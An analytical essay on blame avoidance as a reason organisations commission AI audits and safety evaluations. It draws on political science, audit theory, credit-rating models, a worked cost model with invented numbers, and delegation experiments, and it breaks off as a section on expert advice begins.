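# Blame avoidance as a driver of demand for AI audits and safety evaluations

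## Who buys AI evaluations, and what it means to buy one for cover

An AI evaluation tests or studies what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. An AI audit checks a system, or a company's practices or claims, against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies that build AI systems commission this work, as do organisations that buy the systems for their own use. Governments do some of it themselves and require more of it by law. Some buyers want to find out what is wrong with a system before it hurts anyone. Some want to be able to show that they had it checked if it does hurt someone, and often the same buyer wants both. The second motive is harder to observe because few buyers announce it.

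In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" to mean measuring what a model does. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this when they tested some recent models before they went on sale and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. An example of an audit is the external review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of a report that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote on the risk of sabotage by its AI. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits in the field, but only at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose, where the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust.

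The unsettled part of the definition is "a stated standard". When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for public comment on AI audits, commenters disagreed on whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria, according to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024). As a modest minimum, NTIA said an audit should be able to validate a company's claims about a system's performance and limits, and about the controls around it. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. A buyer therefore has considerable freedom to decide what "audited" means in its own case.

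People also disagree about who counts as an outsider. In first-party work, an organisation's own staff examine its system. They see everything, early enough to change the design, but the public has only the company's word for the result. In quality management, the second party is usually a customer inspecting its supplier. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) instead uses "second-party" for an auditor under contract to the organisation it audits, and keeps "third-party" for one who comes entirely from outside. Brundage and colleagues call both of these third-party and treat payment as a separate problem. Their usage suits AI better, because outsiders who see a developer's non-public information typically do so under a contract with that developer, and the stricter definition would leave very few third parties. A third-party evaluator,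 in this sense, is anyone outside the organisation under examination, whoever pays and however independent they are.

### The buyers, and who can blame them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are responsible for what they release. If a model helps someone break into a hospital network or deletes a customer's files, the victims can sue, the press can find out who approved the release, and investors can sell their shares. Governments can also hold developers responsible. In October 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force warned the laboratories that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By early December, six large AI companies had voluntarily pledged to hire external auditors before the end of the year (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs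 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Procurers are organisations that buy an AI system for their own use, such as employers, hospitals and public agencies. They did not build the system and mostly cannot look inside it, so people blame them for choosing it and for how they used it. A rejected job applicant can sue the employer, and voters can punish a council whose software stopped the wrong person's benefits. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what level of care courts will expect from organisations that adopt frontier AI, and a decision that looked sensible at the time may look negligent after an accident. They present audits as a remedy because an audit lets the adopter document reasonable care beforehand.

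Regulators and legislators seldom pay for audits themselves. They create demand by requiring others to buy them. Illinois, for example, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 at the earliest, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Voters, the press and superiors can blame these officials for letting a dangerous system through or failing to act on warnings.

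In each case, the organisation and the person who signs for the audit have different things to lose. A company can survive losing a lawsuit, but the manager who approved the system may lose their job over it.

### Blame avoidance and accountability cover

Blame avoidance means acting to reduce the blame one would receive for a bad outcome, rather than to prevent the outcome. The idea comes from political science, and most of the research concerns politicians and civil servants. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, apply the term to everything officeholders do to protect their standing when an event might bring blame on them. They trace the behaviour to fear of losing votes, a career, a reputation or a legacy, and they stress that officials respond to the threat they perceive. A politician may therefore do nothing about a real danger to her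 position, or go to great lengths over a small one.

An audit bought in advance is a form of what Hinterleitner and Sager call anticipatory blame avoidance, as opposed to the reactive kind, in which a minister explains himself after a scandal has broken. An official acting in anticipation can try to keep an event from becoming a public issue, or can arrange for some of the blame to fall elsewhere if it does. The second strategy usually involves handing part of the decision to somebody else. In their example, officials who bear political responsibility for granting early parole to potentially dangerous criminals frequently rely on expert commissions to back them up, and can point to the experts if a parolee then attacks someone.

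An executive who approves the release of an AI model can use an audit in the same way. It gives her accountability cover, which is the protection from blame, dismissal or legal liability that a buyer gets by commissioning an audit.

Blame avoidance is a motive for ordering an audit, and cover is a possible effect of having one. Either can occur without the other. An audit that a hospital ordered purely out of concern for patients may protect it in court after an accident, while an executive who orders one purely for protection may still be blamed.

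Cover is sometimes deserved. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, say in a footnote that a favourable audit could help clear a company that had behaved responsibly, and suggest that the fault lay with, say, the user. The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blaming has some value because it can help establish who is responsible. Something similar is probably true of AI, since a manager who expects to answer for a system has a reason to record who checked what, and an injured patient's lawyer can use those records too.

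### Four other reasons to buy

A buyer may make the same purchase to learn about a risk, not to avoid blame. Developers' own staff miss problems because of groupthink or a close launch date, and outsiders bring other expertise. A buyer with this motive wants to hear bad news and would pay for the audit even if nobody else ever knew about it.

The buyer may instead want to convince outsiders of a true claim. A careless developer can publish the same safety statements as a careful one while spending less on safety. An audit that the careless developer would fail lets customers tell the two apart. This buyer needs publicity, an auditor the audience trusts, and a test hard enough that a bad system would fail.

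A third kind of buyer buys an audit because the law requires one. New York City makes employers that use AI hiring tools commission independent bias audits, and an employer may comply without having any view on bias or blame. Such a buyer would probably purchase whatever the law accepts and stop if the city repealed it.

The last of the four buyers wants insurance or a sale. Some insurers exclude harms from AI because they cannot price them, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would supply the data they need to do so. Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help developers win contracts, particularly with governments and in regulated industries. In these cases the insurer or the customer largely decides what the audit must check.

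An audit that reveals a defect, makes a claim believable or helps win a contract is useful even if nothing ever goes wrong. Cover is useful only after harm or an accusation of harm, and how useful it is depends on what a judge, a board or a journalist thinks of the decision to commission the audit. Insurance also pays out after harm, but it provides money and doesn't shift the blame. One test for the motive is whether the buyer would still want this audit, in this form, if it knew that nobody would ever hold it responsible. The test is rough because the motives overlap. Breaking an audit law is itself blameworthy, so a New York employer who says he is only complying may also be covering himself. Brundage and colleagues offer the documentation of reasonable care as a reason for confidence in adopting AI, but such documentation also provides cover.

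### One purchase, several motives

Suppose a hospital is about to buy an AI system that reads chest X-rays to sort urgent cases from routine ones, and four parties sincerely support an audit of it. The head of radiology worries that the system will miss collapsed lungs in elderly patients. The hospital's insurer wants an outside report on file. The vendor wants a success story for its brochure and offers to pay half the audit fee. The chief operating officer, who has to sign the contract, remembers a colleague elsewhere who lost her job over a failed records system.

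Two bids come in at the same price. A well-known accounting firm offers to check the vendor's documents against a published standard and issue a certificate. A small university group offers to run the system on 3,000 of the hospital's old scans, including extra scans from elderly patients, and count the misses. The radiologist wants the university group because its test will answer her question. The operating officer may well prefer the accounting firm because its name will carry weight with a board of inquiry.

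The hospital's choice of evaluator does not by itself show whether anyone is buying cover. The hospital might pick the accounting firm because the insurer recognises only that firm's certificate. Or the operating officer might agree to the university group's better test, but insist that the results go to the hospital's lawyers first and that the system start work on the first of the month regardless of the count.

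So this purchase has more than one motive. An outsider can at best hope to learn which of them decided the scope of the work, the choice of auditor, and how the hospital used the findings.

Disputes about real arrangements tend to be about terms like these. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in the development of more capable models. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. He said the purpose was to convince outsiders. The critics Krywko interviewed objected to the conditions. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, thought that evaluators who sit among the staff would come to identify with them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected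 that Anthropic would keep a right to redact sensitive, privileged or proprietary material. Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expected commercial and political considerations to determine what was cut.

### Audit-washing, and the reply to it

The main charge against AI audits as buyers now commission them is audit-washing, a term NTIA credits to Goodman and Tréhu. In this practice, which resembles greenwashing, a company takes credit for passing an audit that is weak or lacks clear standards. Goodman and Tréhu argue that a poor audit is meaningless and, more seriously, that it can do damage by deflecting attention from the harms it was supposed to reduce, or even excusing them. If they are right, an audit bought for cover can hurt people other than the buyer.

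Their examples best support the milder claim, that an outside review can reassure people without informing them. HireVue, which sells AI for hiring, advertised its product as having passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the audit's scope and the auditors' independence, and people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the result. Google, in a privacy assessment for the US Federal Trade Commission, submitted a report suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Neither case is much evidence of blame avoidance, because other motives explain the purchases at least as well. HireVue had a product to sell, and Google had a legal duty, since the commission imposes such assessments on companies when it settles privacy cases with them.

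Defenders of auditing can reply that an audit bought for cover may still find defects, because a competent auditor will notice a system's defects whatever the buyer hoped for. The buyer may also have a selfish reason to hire a competent auditor, since a demanding audit ought to impress a judge more than one that nobody could fail. That reason holds only if the people who assign blame can tell a demanding audit from a weak one, and the HireVue case leaves room for doubt about how easily they can.

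The best illustration of the reply comes from Goodman and Tréhu themselves. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit after pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. One would expect a company in that situation to want cover, though the history does not prove that Facebook did. The lead auditor was Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in July 2020, was 89 pages long and scathing. The auditors called the decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights, and judged the company's whole approach "too reactive and piecemeal".

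Goodman and Tréhu accept that the auditors showed real independence, but they treat the case as an example of the limits of auditing because nothing obliged the company to act on the findings it had paid for. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. In autumn 2021, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revived many of the same criticisms. Murphy maintained that year that the audit had produced important and tangible results, which the new crisis had overshadowed.

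## Theories of why organisations pay for audits

Outsiders cannot tell from the history of Facebook's civil rights audit why the company bought one. To infer the motive, they would need some idea of how a buyer who wants protection from blame behaves differently from one who wants information. Political scientists, accounting scholars and economists have worked on versions of this question for decades, though they wrote about ministers, company accounts and credit ratings rather than AI.

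### Blame in politics

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, found that voters have a "negativity bias", meaning that they are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians therefore care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. They keep awkward issues off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass the buck and jump on bandwagons. They even give up discretion that could have earned them credit, which is hard to explain if they mainly want credit or good policy.

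How well Weaver's account of blame avoidance applies to AI depends on the buyer. A hospital manager who approves a scan-reading system gets little thanks if it works and a lot of attention if it fails, which is roughly the position Weaver described. The head of a frontier developer fits that description less closely, because a successful release brings him fame and money. If Weaver's reasoning holds, the manager should be willing to pay more for protection, relative to the danger, than the head of the developer.

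Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, sort the ways of avoiding blame into agency, policy and presentational strategies. Agency strategies limit an official's formal responsibility, usually through delegation. Policy strategies replace the official's judgement with a rule or procedure, or favour the policy that will attract the least criticism. Presentational strategies try to sway public opinion through spin, excuses and justifications. An audit can serve any of these purposes. A developer that hires an auditor delegates part of a judgement. If it also adopts a rule of releasing only models that pass a given test, it no longer has to defend its own judgement about each release. Its press office can also quote the audit certificate.

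Delegation and rules deflect blame only if they were in place before a scandal breaks, though officials can still make excuses afterwards. Hinterleitner and Sager add that hasty arrangements lack credibility, and that someone who prepared has more people to point to once public accusations start. So a buyer has a reason to commission an audit long before anyone complains, even if she has no worries about the system.

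In their account, an official who hands a decision to somebody else can't easily claim credit if it turns out well, so officials should delegate most where they expect the most blame. Audits probably avoid much of this trade-off, because an executive whose product succeeds loses no credit for having had it audited and may advertise the audit. If so, audits should appeal to buyers even where blame is only moderately likely, unlike the expert commissions and arm's-length agencies that political scientists usually study.

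Paying for an audit may not protect the buyer from blame. Hood and colleagues studied about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two British exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, some 16,700 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, a dispute over grade boundaries forced a large regrading exercise. Ministers in both countries had already delegated the exams to separate public bodies, but within two to three weeks they had admitted both the problem and their responsibility for it. The English education secretary, Estelle Morris, resigned about four weeks after the chair of the exams authority left. Hood and colleagues concluded that the findings cast doubt on whether delegation protects ministers from criticism over operational failures, and on how well presentational strategies work. Two cases can't settle either question. Even if an audit gives no protection, a buyer may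 still pay for one if she expects it to protect her.

### Audit as ritual, and the auditor's own risk

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), focused more on how audits affect the organisations that undergo them. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he argued that auditing had spread through British public life with little evidence that it worked. Auditors often checked an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls were supposed to govern, and their reports were more reliable at reassuring people than at informing them. Such an audit is a ritual because carrying it out in the accepted way makes an organisation look legitimate, largely regardless of what the auditor learns.

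An LSE case study of Power's research describes value-for-money auditing, which was meant to make organisations focus on outcomes and on whether policies worked. Power found that they focused instead on cost efficiency and measurable outputs. An AI developer could respond to audits in the same way, by working on the benchmark scores an auditor collects while neglecting failures that nobody measures.

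Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, made the blame motive explicit. He distinguished primary risk, such as the risk that a company's accounts contain a serious error, from secondary risk, the risk that whoever should have caught the error will lose money or reputation over it. He thought auditors had come to include risks to themselves in what they called "audit risk", and that professionals of all kinds were spending more of their time protecting themselves.

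Both the buyer of an audit and the auditor may want protection. An auditor who worries about being sued has a reason to write little that anyone could hold against her, and Power predicted that audit reports would become standardised, with defensive, uninformative wording. He compared them to the references that universities write for students, which had become so bland that employers were hiring consultants to make their own searches. A bland report is of little use to a buyer who wants to know what is wrong, though it may suit one who only needs to show that an audit took place.

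Power raises an objection to his own distinction. If a company's main asset is its reputation, then a threat to its reputation is a primary risk, and guarding against it is rational. He replies that the distinction still matters for individuals inside the organisation who fear being blamed personally. He also doubts that reforming liability law would change much, because defensive habits have become part of how people work and nobody gains by being the first to give them up.

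Power's evidence for the trend is thin. He began by reading twenty years of back issues of two accountancy magazines, and he called the resulting observations impressionistic. In a later essay (2016), he gave a less gloomy picture, in which people who work with risk management sometimes resist the "logic of auditability" and sometimes succumb to it.

### Monitoring, information, insurance and imitation

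Economists first asked why companies bought audits before any law required them to. Wanda Wallace gave three explanations in *The Economic Role of the Audit in Free and Regulated Markets* (1980), the first of which she called monitoring. Shareholders who can't watch a manager expect her to take some of their money for herself, so they pay her less. An honest manager therefore gains by volunteering for an audit, provided that it costs less than the pay she would otherwise lose.

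Wallace's information explanation is simpler. Investors make better decisions with reliable figures, as do managers, so both are willing to pay for checking.

Of her explanations, insurance is the closest to blame avoidance. If a company fails and its investors sue, they can also sue the auditor, and a large audit firm has money to pay damages. Having an auditor as a fellow defendant therefore reduces the expected losses of managers and of the bankers and lawyers who helped sell the shares. Share prices provide some evidence that investors value this insurance. In Wallace's view, managers go to auditors for it rather than to insurance companies partly because audits had become so normal that going without one could itself look negligent.

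That last point describes accountability cover more than insurance, since it works even if the auditor never pays anybody. If an auditor's contract caps its liability at its fee, the buyer gets almost no insurance, but the report may still satisfy a board of inquiry. The auditor's liability probably also affects the quality of the audit. An auditor that may have to pay for what it misses has a stronger reason to look carefully than one that risks only its reputation. How much stronger depends on whether anyone ever finds out what the auditor missed.

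Economists have since built many mathematical models of auditing. Ye (2023) organises them around why people need audits, what determines how auditors work and report, and how the parties deal with one another. But some of the models most relevant to blame come from outside accounting.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains why a manager might copy a decision that she privately thinks is wrong. In their model some managers are able and others are poor, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Able managers receive useful signals about whether an investment will pay off, while poor ones receive noise. Able managers tend to receive the same signal, because they are looking at the same facts, so they are usually wrong together. Poor managers make unrelated mistakes. An employer who sees a manager fail alone will therefore suspect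 that she is poor, but if her colleagues failed in the same way, the employer will think it more likely that they were all unlucky. As a result, a manager who decides after a colleague will copy him even when her own signal points the other way. Scharfstein and Stein call this sharing the blame. The effect would disappear if able managers' errors were independent.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of an auditor. If every hospital in the region uses the well-known accounting firm, an operating officer who also uses it can say she made the same choice as her peers when it misses something. If she picks the university group and it misses something, people will ask why she thought she knew better. This suggests that a few auditors will dominate, even if a newcomer is more accurate. Copying can also be sensible, because the other hospitals may know something about the firm that she doesn't.

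### Reports that the buyer can choose

A buyer can get a flattering report without corrupting anybody. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, every rating agency is honest and right on average, but makes errors. The company that issues a bond collects several ratings and publishes the best. Investors don't allow for this selection, so they overvalue the bond.

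Suppose that agencies score a bond out of 100, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the issuer publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high by 5.6 points on average when it has two to choose from, and by 8.5 when it has three. Errors are larger for complex bonds, so issuers gain more from shopping for ratings, and Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers may sell more complex products for this reason. AI systems are complex and nobody has settled how to judge them, so competent evaluators could easily disagree about the same model. A developer that can choose which evaluation to publish could exploit that disagreement.

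*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. In its model, an agency can call a bad investment good, but risks losing future business if people find out. Some investors are sophisticated, and the rest trust whatever rating they see. Agencies inflate their ratings when many investors are trusting, or when their reputation is worth little compared with the fee. Competition can make this worse, because a company that dislikes one agency's rating can take its business to another.

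Both models depend on an audience that takes at least some reports at face value. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, described a market that doesn't need one. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) he argued that rating agencies are really selling a "regulatory licence". American rules let some institutions hold certain bonds only if an approved agency had rated them highly, or let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A high rating was therefore valuable even if everyone in the market thought it worthless as a judgement.

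Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris modelled this in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), with fully rational investors. In their model, when regulators favour highly rated bonds, more bonds get high ratings, but the ratings can become either more or less informative. If the legal advantage is large enough, the agency stops investigating and hands out high ratings, because that is what its customers are paying for. This seems to me the more worrying result for AI audits, because educating the audience would not fix it. A law that reduced liability for any developer with a clean report would create the same kind of advantage.

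### A model of the shield

The following model is a simple illustration with invented numbers, and does not appear in any of these works. It is meant to isolate how protection from blame changes the kind of audit a buyer wants.

Let *p* be the probability that an AI system has a serious defect. If there is one, the audit finds it with probability *q*, which is the audit's sensitivity. The buyer fixes any defect that the audit finds, at a cost of *R*, including the cost of delay. A defect that the audit misses goes on to cause harm, and the buyer then loses *L* from blame. But the buyer also holds a clean audit report, which removes a share *s* of that loss. This share is the shield. With a fee of *F(q)*, the buyer's expected cost is

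$$F(q) + p\,[\,qR + (1-q)(1-s)L\,]$$

A slightly more sensitive audit is worth buying if it lowers this total. When the shield is the same for every audit, that happens only if

$$(1-s)L > R + \frac{F'(q)}{p}$$

where *F′(q)* is the rate at which the fee rises with sensitivity. The left side is what a missed defect still costs the buyer after the shield has done its work. The right side is the cost of fixing a defect, plus the extra fee for each additional defect caught.

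In this example, the chance of a defect is one in ten (*p* = 0.1), a repair costs 20 and the loss from blame is 100. An accurate audit finds 90% of defects and a weak one finds 10%. For now, the two audits are assumed to have the same fee, so the expected costs below leave it out.

| Shield | Accurate audit (*q* = 0.9) | Weak audit (*q* = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (*s* = 0) | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Same for both audits (*s* = 0.9) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
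| Equal to the audit's sensitivity (*s* = *q*) | 1.9 | 8.3 |

Without a shield, the buyer clearly prefers the accurate audit. With a shield of 0.9 for both audits, the weak one is cheaper for the buyer, because a missed defect now costs the buyer only 10, while a discovered one costs 20 to fix. The chance of harm to people outside the organisation is 9% with the weak audit and 1% with the accurate one, but their losses affect the buyer only through blame, most of which the shield removes.

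The buyer may pay even for an audit that never finds anything. Without an audit, the buyer's average cost is 10. An audit with zero sensitivity and a shield of 0.9 reduces this to 1, so the buyer would pay a fee of up to 9.

If the fees are equal, the weak audit costs the buyer less overall once the shield exceeds 0.8. If the accurate audit's fee is 2.4 higher, a shield of 0.5 is enough. But some losses remain whatever the shield. A developer whose faulty model wrecks its own data centre has to rebuild it no matter who gets the blame. If each missed defect also costs the buyer 15 in this way, the accurate audit is cheaper again even with a shield of 0.9, at 2.05 against 2.45. The shield should therefore reduce audit quality most where the harm falls mainly on other people.

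Demand for accuracy also returns if a more accurate audit gives better protection. The last row of the table shows a simple case in which the shield equals the sensitivity. The accurate audit costs the same as before, but the weak one costs 8.3 because a judge or a board no longer gives much credit for it. In general, when the shield rises with sensitivity at a rate of *s′(q)*, the left side of the condition above gains the term (1−*q*)*s′(q)L*.

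Those who assign blame don't need to be very discerning for buyers to choose accurate audits, at least if fees are equal. Suppose an accurate audit still gives a shield of 0.9. The buyer will switch to it once the weak audit's shield falls below about 0.81. If the accurate audit costs 2.4 more, the weak audit's shield has to fall to about 0.54, which requires much more discernment than can easily be expected of a judge who has never read an AI evaluation. In either case the buyer responds to the shield she expects, so a court's ability to tell good audits from bad ones doesn't help unless buyers know about it.

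So far the buyer has fixed every defect that the audit found. Suppose instead that she can ignore a finding, that the finding stays private, and that her shield of 0.9 still holds. Ignoring the defect costs her 10 and fixing it costs 20, so she ignores it. A legislator might respond by penalising buyers who know about a defect and do nothing, which raises the cost of ignoring it to 150. The buyer would then fix the defects she knows about, at a cost of 20 each. But a defect she never hears of would still cost her only 10, so she has a reason to choose an audit that won't reveal defects.

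When a defect is very expensive to fix, the penalty can discourage the buyer from looking for it, even without a shield. Suppose the repair costs 200. A known defect will cost her 150, because paying the penalty is cheaper than the repair, and an unknown one will cost her 100. The accurate audit then has an expected cost of 14.5 before the fee, compared with 10 for no audit. If the legislator raised the cost of harm from an unaudited system to 150 as well, the expected cost of having no audit would rise to 15, and the buyer would choose the weak audit, at 10.5.

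The model leaves out false alarms and any benefit the buyer gets from an audit through sales or knowledge she can use elsewhere. It also treats the organisation as one person. If the company pays for repairs but the manager who signs is the one who would lose her job, she may want a more accurate audit than the company does. She may want a less accurate one if her bonus depends on the launch date.

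### Five tests of motive

One has to infer from buyers' behaviour whether they want protection from blame. Each of the following tests is for a pattern of behaviour that this motive would produce, but at least one of the innocent motives can also produce it.

Hinterleitner and Sager accept that anticipatory blame avoidance is hard to observe directly, and suggest comparing sectors that differ in how much blame officials can expect. For audits, the ideal comparison is between two equally dangerous AI systems, only one of which interests journalists. An organisation that buys audits to protect itself from blame will audit the one in the news. The results may not be clear-cut, however. Hood and Rothstein (2001) compared six British systems of risk regulation in *Risk regulation under pressure*. Only three had faced substantial pressure to become more open, and those three responded in varied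 ways that only partly fitted a theory of blame prevention. The main rival explanation is that organisations buy audits to learn about risks. A scandal at another company attracts blame, but it also shows everyone else what can go wrong. To distinguish the two motives, it helps to check whether buyers then test for the particular defect that the scandal exposed or just buy an audit.

A buyer can easily lower an audit's sensitivity, without hiring a bad auditor, by leaving something out. But a scope may also be narrow because the buyer only wants to comply with a narrow law, or because the budget is small. A buyer who wants to learn may choose a narrow scope too, as the radiologist did when she asked about missed findings in elderly patients. So the choice of what to leave out is better evidence of the buyer's motive than the narrowness of the scope. An omission is suspicious when the buyer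 has reason to expect trouble in the part of the system left out.

Scharfstein and Stein's argument suggests that an organisation that buys an audit to avoid blame will choose the auditor that everyone else uses. But a seller who wants to convince customers of a true claim will make the same choice, as will a buyer whose insurer accepts only certain firms. Where nobody has measured auditors' accuracy, a famous name is also a reasonable guide to quality, because an established firm has more to lose from a bad mistake. Choosing a famous firm is therefore good evidence of blame avoidance only where buyers can see accuracy figures that favour another firm.

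One sign of whether an organisation wants an audit to learn from it or to protect itself from blame is whether it agrees, before the results are in, to publish bad ones. A published list of defects weakens that protection and also proves that the buyer knew about them. *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* (Hood, 2007) examines how the wish to avoid blame can frustrate demands for openness in government, and it probably has the same effect on audits. A buyer who sincerely wants to learn may also refuse, because staff may talk more freely to an auditor who won't publish, and because a report on an unrepaired security flaw is useful to attackers. Delaying publication until the flaw is repaired would deal with the second worry, so a buyer who refuses even that is harder to excuse. Agreement to publish is better evidence of good faith than refusal is of bad faith, but only if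 the test was hard enough that the system might have failed it.

One test of why an organisation buys audits is whether the findings change its decisions. An audit that could not have changed the release date, the design or the contract had no value as information, though it may have had other uses. A single case proves little, because a sound system may pass and go ahead as planned. Over many audits, some should find serious problems, and a buyer who wanted to learn should sometimes delay or cancel. A buyer who ignores findings may be seeking protection from blame, but may also only want to comply with a law that requires an audit and nothing more. A buyer seeking protection from blame will also fix what the auditor finds if the penalty for known defects is heavy, so a good record of repairs doesn't show that the buyer wanted to learn unless the auditor was free to look where defects were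 likely.

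## Experiments on whether delegation and expert approval reduce blame

Estelle Morris lost her job after the English exam dispute even though others ran the exams, but nobody can say how much blame she would have received if she had run them herself. An experiment can answer that kind of question because a researcher can change only who made the decision and measure how much blame each person receives.

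### Handing over the decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put Zurich students into groups of four, each with a principal, a deputy and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to share, worth about $2.40 a point. The points could be divided in only two ways. The fair division gave everybody 5 points, and the unfair one gave the principal and the deputy 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The principal could choose the division herself or hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it.

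The receivers can then punish. Before learning what happened, each receiver decides how many points to take from the other players in every possible case. The computer picks one receiver at random and carries out her decision for the case that occurred. She can give up 1 point to remove up to 7 points from the others.

In the main version of the experiment, with 144 students, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a principal who chose the unfair division herself. If she delegated and the deputy chose the same division, they took only 1.31 from her and 3.96 from him. Avoiding punishment was one reason to delegate, since 56% of principals delegated in this version, compared with 17% in a version without punishment. The effect persisted with experience. When other students played ten rounds in changing groups, receivers still punished principals less if they delegated, and delegation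 rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

The deputy in this game has a real choice, so receivers have good reason to blame him for choosing badly. An auditor rarely has such a choice, because the company usually decides whether to release a model or sign a contract. For audits, it therefore matters what happens when the deputy has less power.

Oexl (2012), in *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups*, describes a similar game that she ran with Zachary Grossman and 236 participants in California. The deputy could only decide which receiver got $2 and which got nothing, while he and the principal took $9 each, so a principal who delegated ruled out a fair division, and everyone could see this. Delegating still cut the principal's average punishment from $2.58 to $1.92, while the deputy's rose from $0.95 to $1.72. In another version, the deputy just pressed a button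 that made the computer choose between the two unfair divisions. The deputy's punishment hardly rose, but the principal's still fell from $2.17 to $1.64. That version had only 32 receivers, and the fall was statistically significant in one of Oexl's two tests.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, had 64 people play a game in which a principal could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to split it to an intermediary. If she sold for the full $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share. A fourth player could then reduce the principal's earnings at no cost. A principal who kept the $10 directly lost $5.22 on average, and one who made the same $10 by selling lost $4.30. In a variant where the principal could permit a third person to take money, punishment did not fall reliably. Coffman concludes that an intermediary reduces punishment by putting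 distance between the wrongdoer and the result. If that is right, an executive may not get much protection from an auditor who appears in the company's records but does not come between the executive and the result.

The table gives the average punishment the principal received after an unfair result. It includes a version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game in which the principal could delegate only to a die.

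| Game | Who or what the principal delegated to | Punishment if she acted directly | Punishment if she delegated | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A deputy free to be fair | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 69% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A die with a 40% chance of an unfair result | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 36% |
| Oexl | A deputy who could not be fair | $2.58 | $1.92 | 26% |
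| Coffman | A buyer with nothing left to share | $5.22 | $4.30 | 18% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the games differed in their stakes and in what punishment cost. Still, the principal escaped much more of the punishment when someone with a real choice had made the decision. In the earlier invented example with equal fees, even a 69% reduction in punishment would be too small to make the weak audit cheaper, though it would be enough if the accurate audit cost noticeably more.

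Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how far each player's move raised the chance of the unfair result. Suppose receivers expect a share *α* of principals to choose the unfair division themselves and a share *δ* to delegate, and expect a share *β* of deputies to be unfair. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair result is *α* + *δβ*. Delegating changes it to *β*, and the deputy's unfair choice then raises it to 1. If delegating raised the chance, the principal's share of the responsibility is

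$$\frac{\beta-\alpha-\delta\beta}{1-\alpha-\delta\beta}$$

In the main game, 17% of principals were unfair, 56% delegated, and 40% of the deputies they delegated to were unfair. Under the formula, the principal then bears only 1 or 2% of the responsibility. Receivers gave her a quarter of the pair's total punishment, which is more than the formula implies. But if receivers expected 90% of deputies to be unfair, and nothing else changed, her share of the responsibility under the formula would be 69%. By the same reasoning, an executive gets little protection from blame by using an auditor known to approve nearly everything.

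Oexl's results make me doubt that people are so discerning. The deputies in her experiment were certain to produce an unfair result, so the formula assigns all the responsibility to the principal. Receivers nevertheless spared the principal a quarter of the punishment and blamed a deputy who couldn't have prevented anything. An audit too narrow to stop a dangerous release might similarly give its buyer some protection.

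The deputies in these games were chosen by lottery, whereas a company picks its auditor. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The experiments did not measure how much anyone blamed the principals, so they don't show whether hiring an agent reduces blame. They do suggest that hiring an agent makes it easier to get a selfish result without choosing it oneself.

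An executive who keeps the final decision may also keep most of the blame. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about a disastrous oil spill for which two companies shared responsibility. One had made the decisions about a faulty rig, and the other had installed it. Participants judged the first company more responsible. In further experiments, people who carried out somebody else's decision were blamed if it turned out badly but not praised if it turned out well. Auditors don't carry out the release of a model, but if the public also blames them for bad outcomes without praising them for good ones, they have a reason to charge for the risk or to promise as little as possible.

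### When an expert approves and when an expert warns

Most AI audits give an opinion on a decision that someone else will make. Medical experiments come closer to this, because the doctor gets advice and can ignore it.

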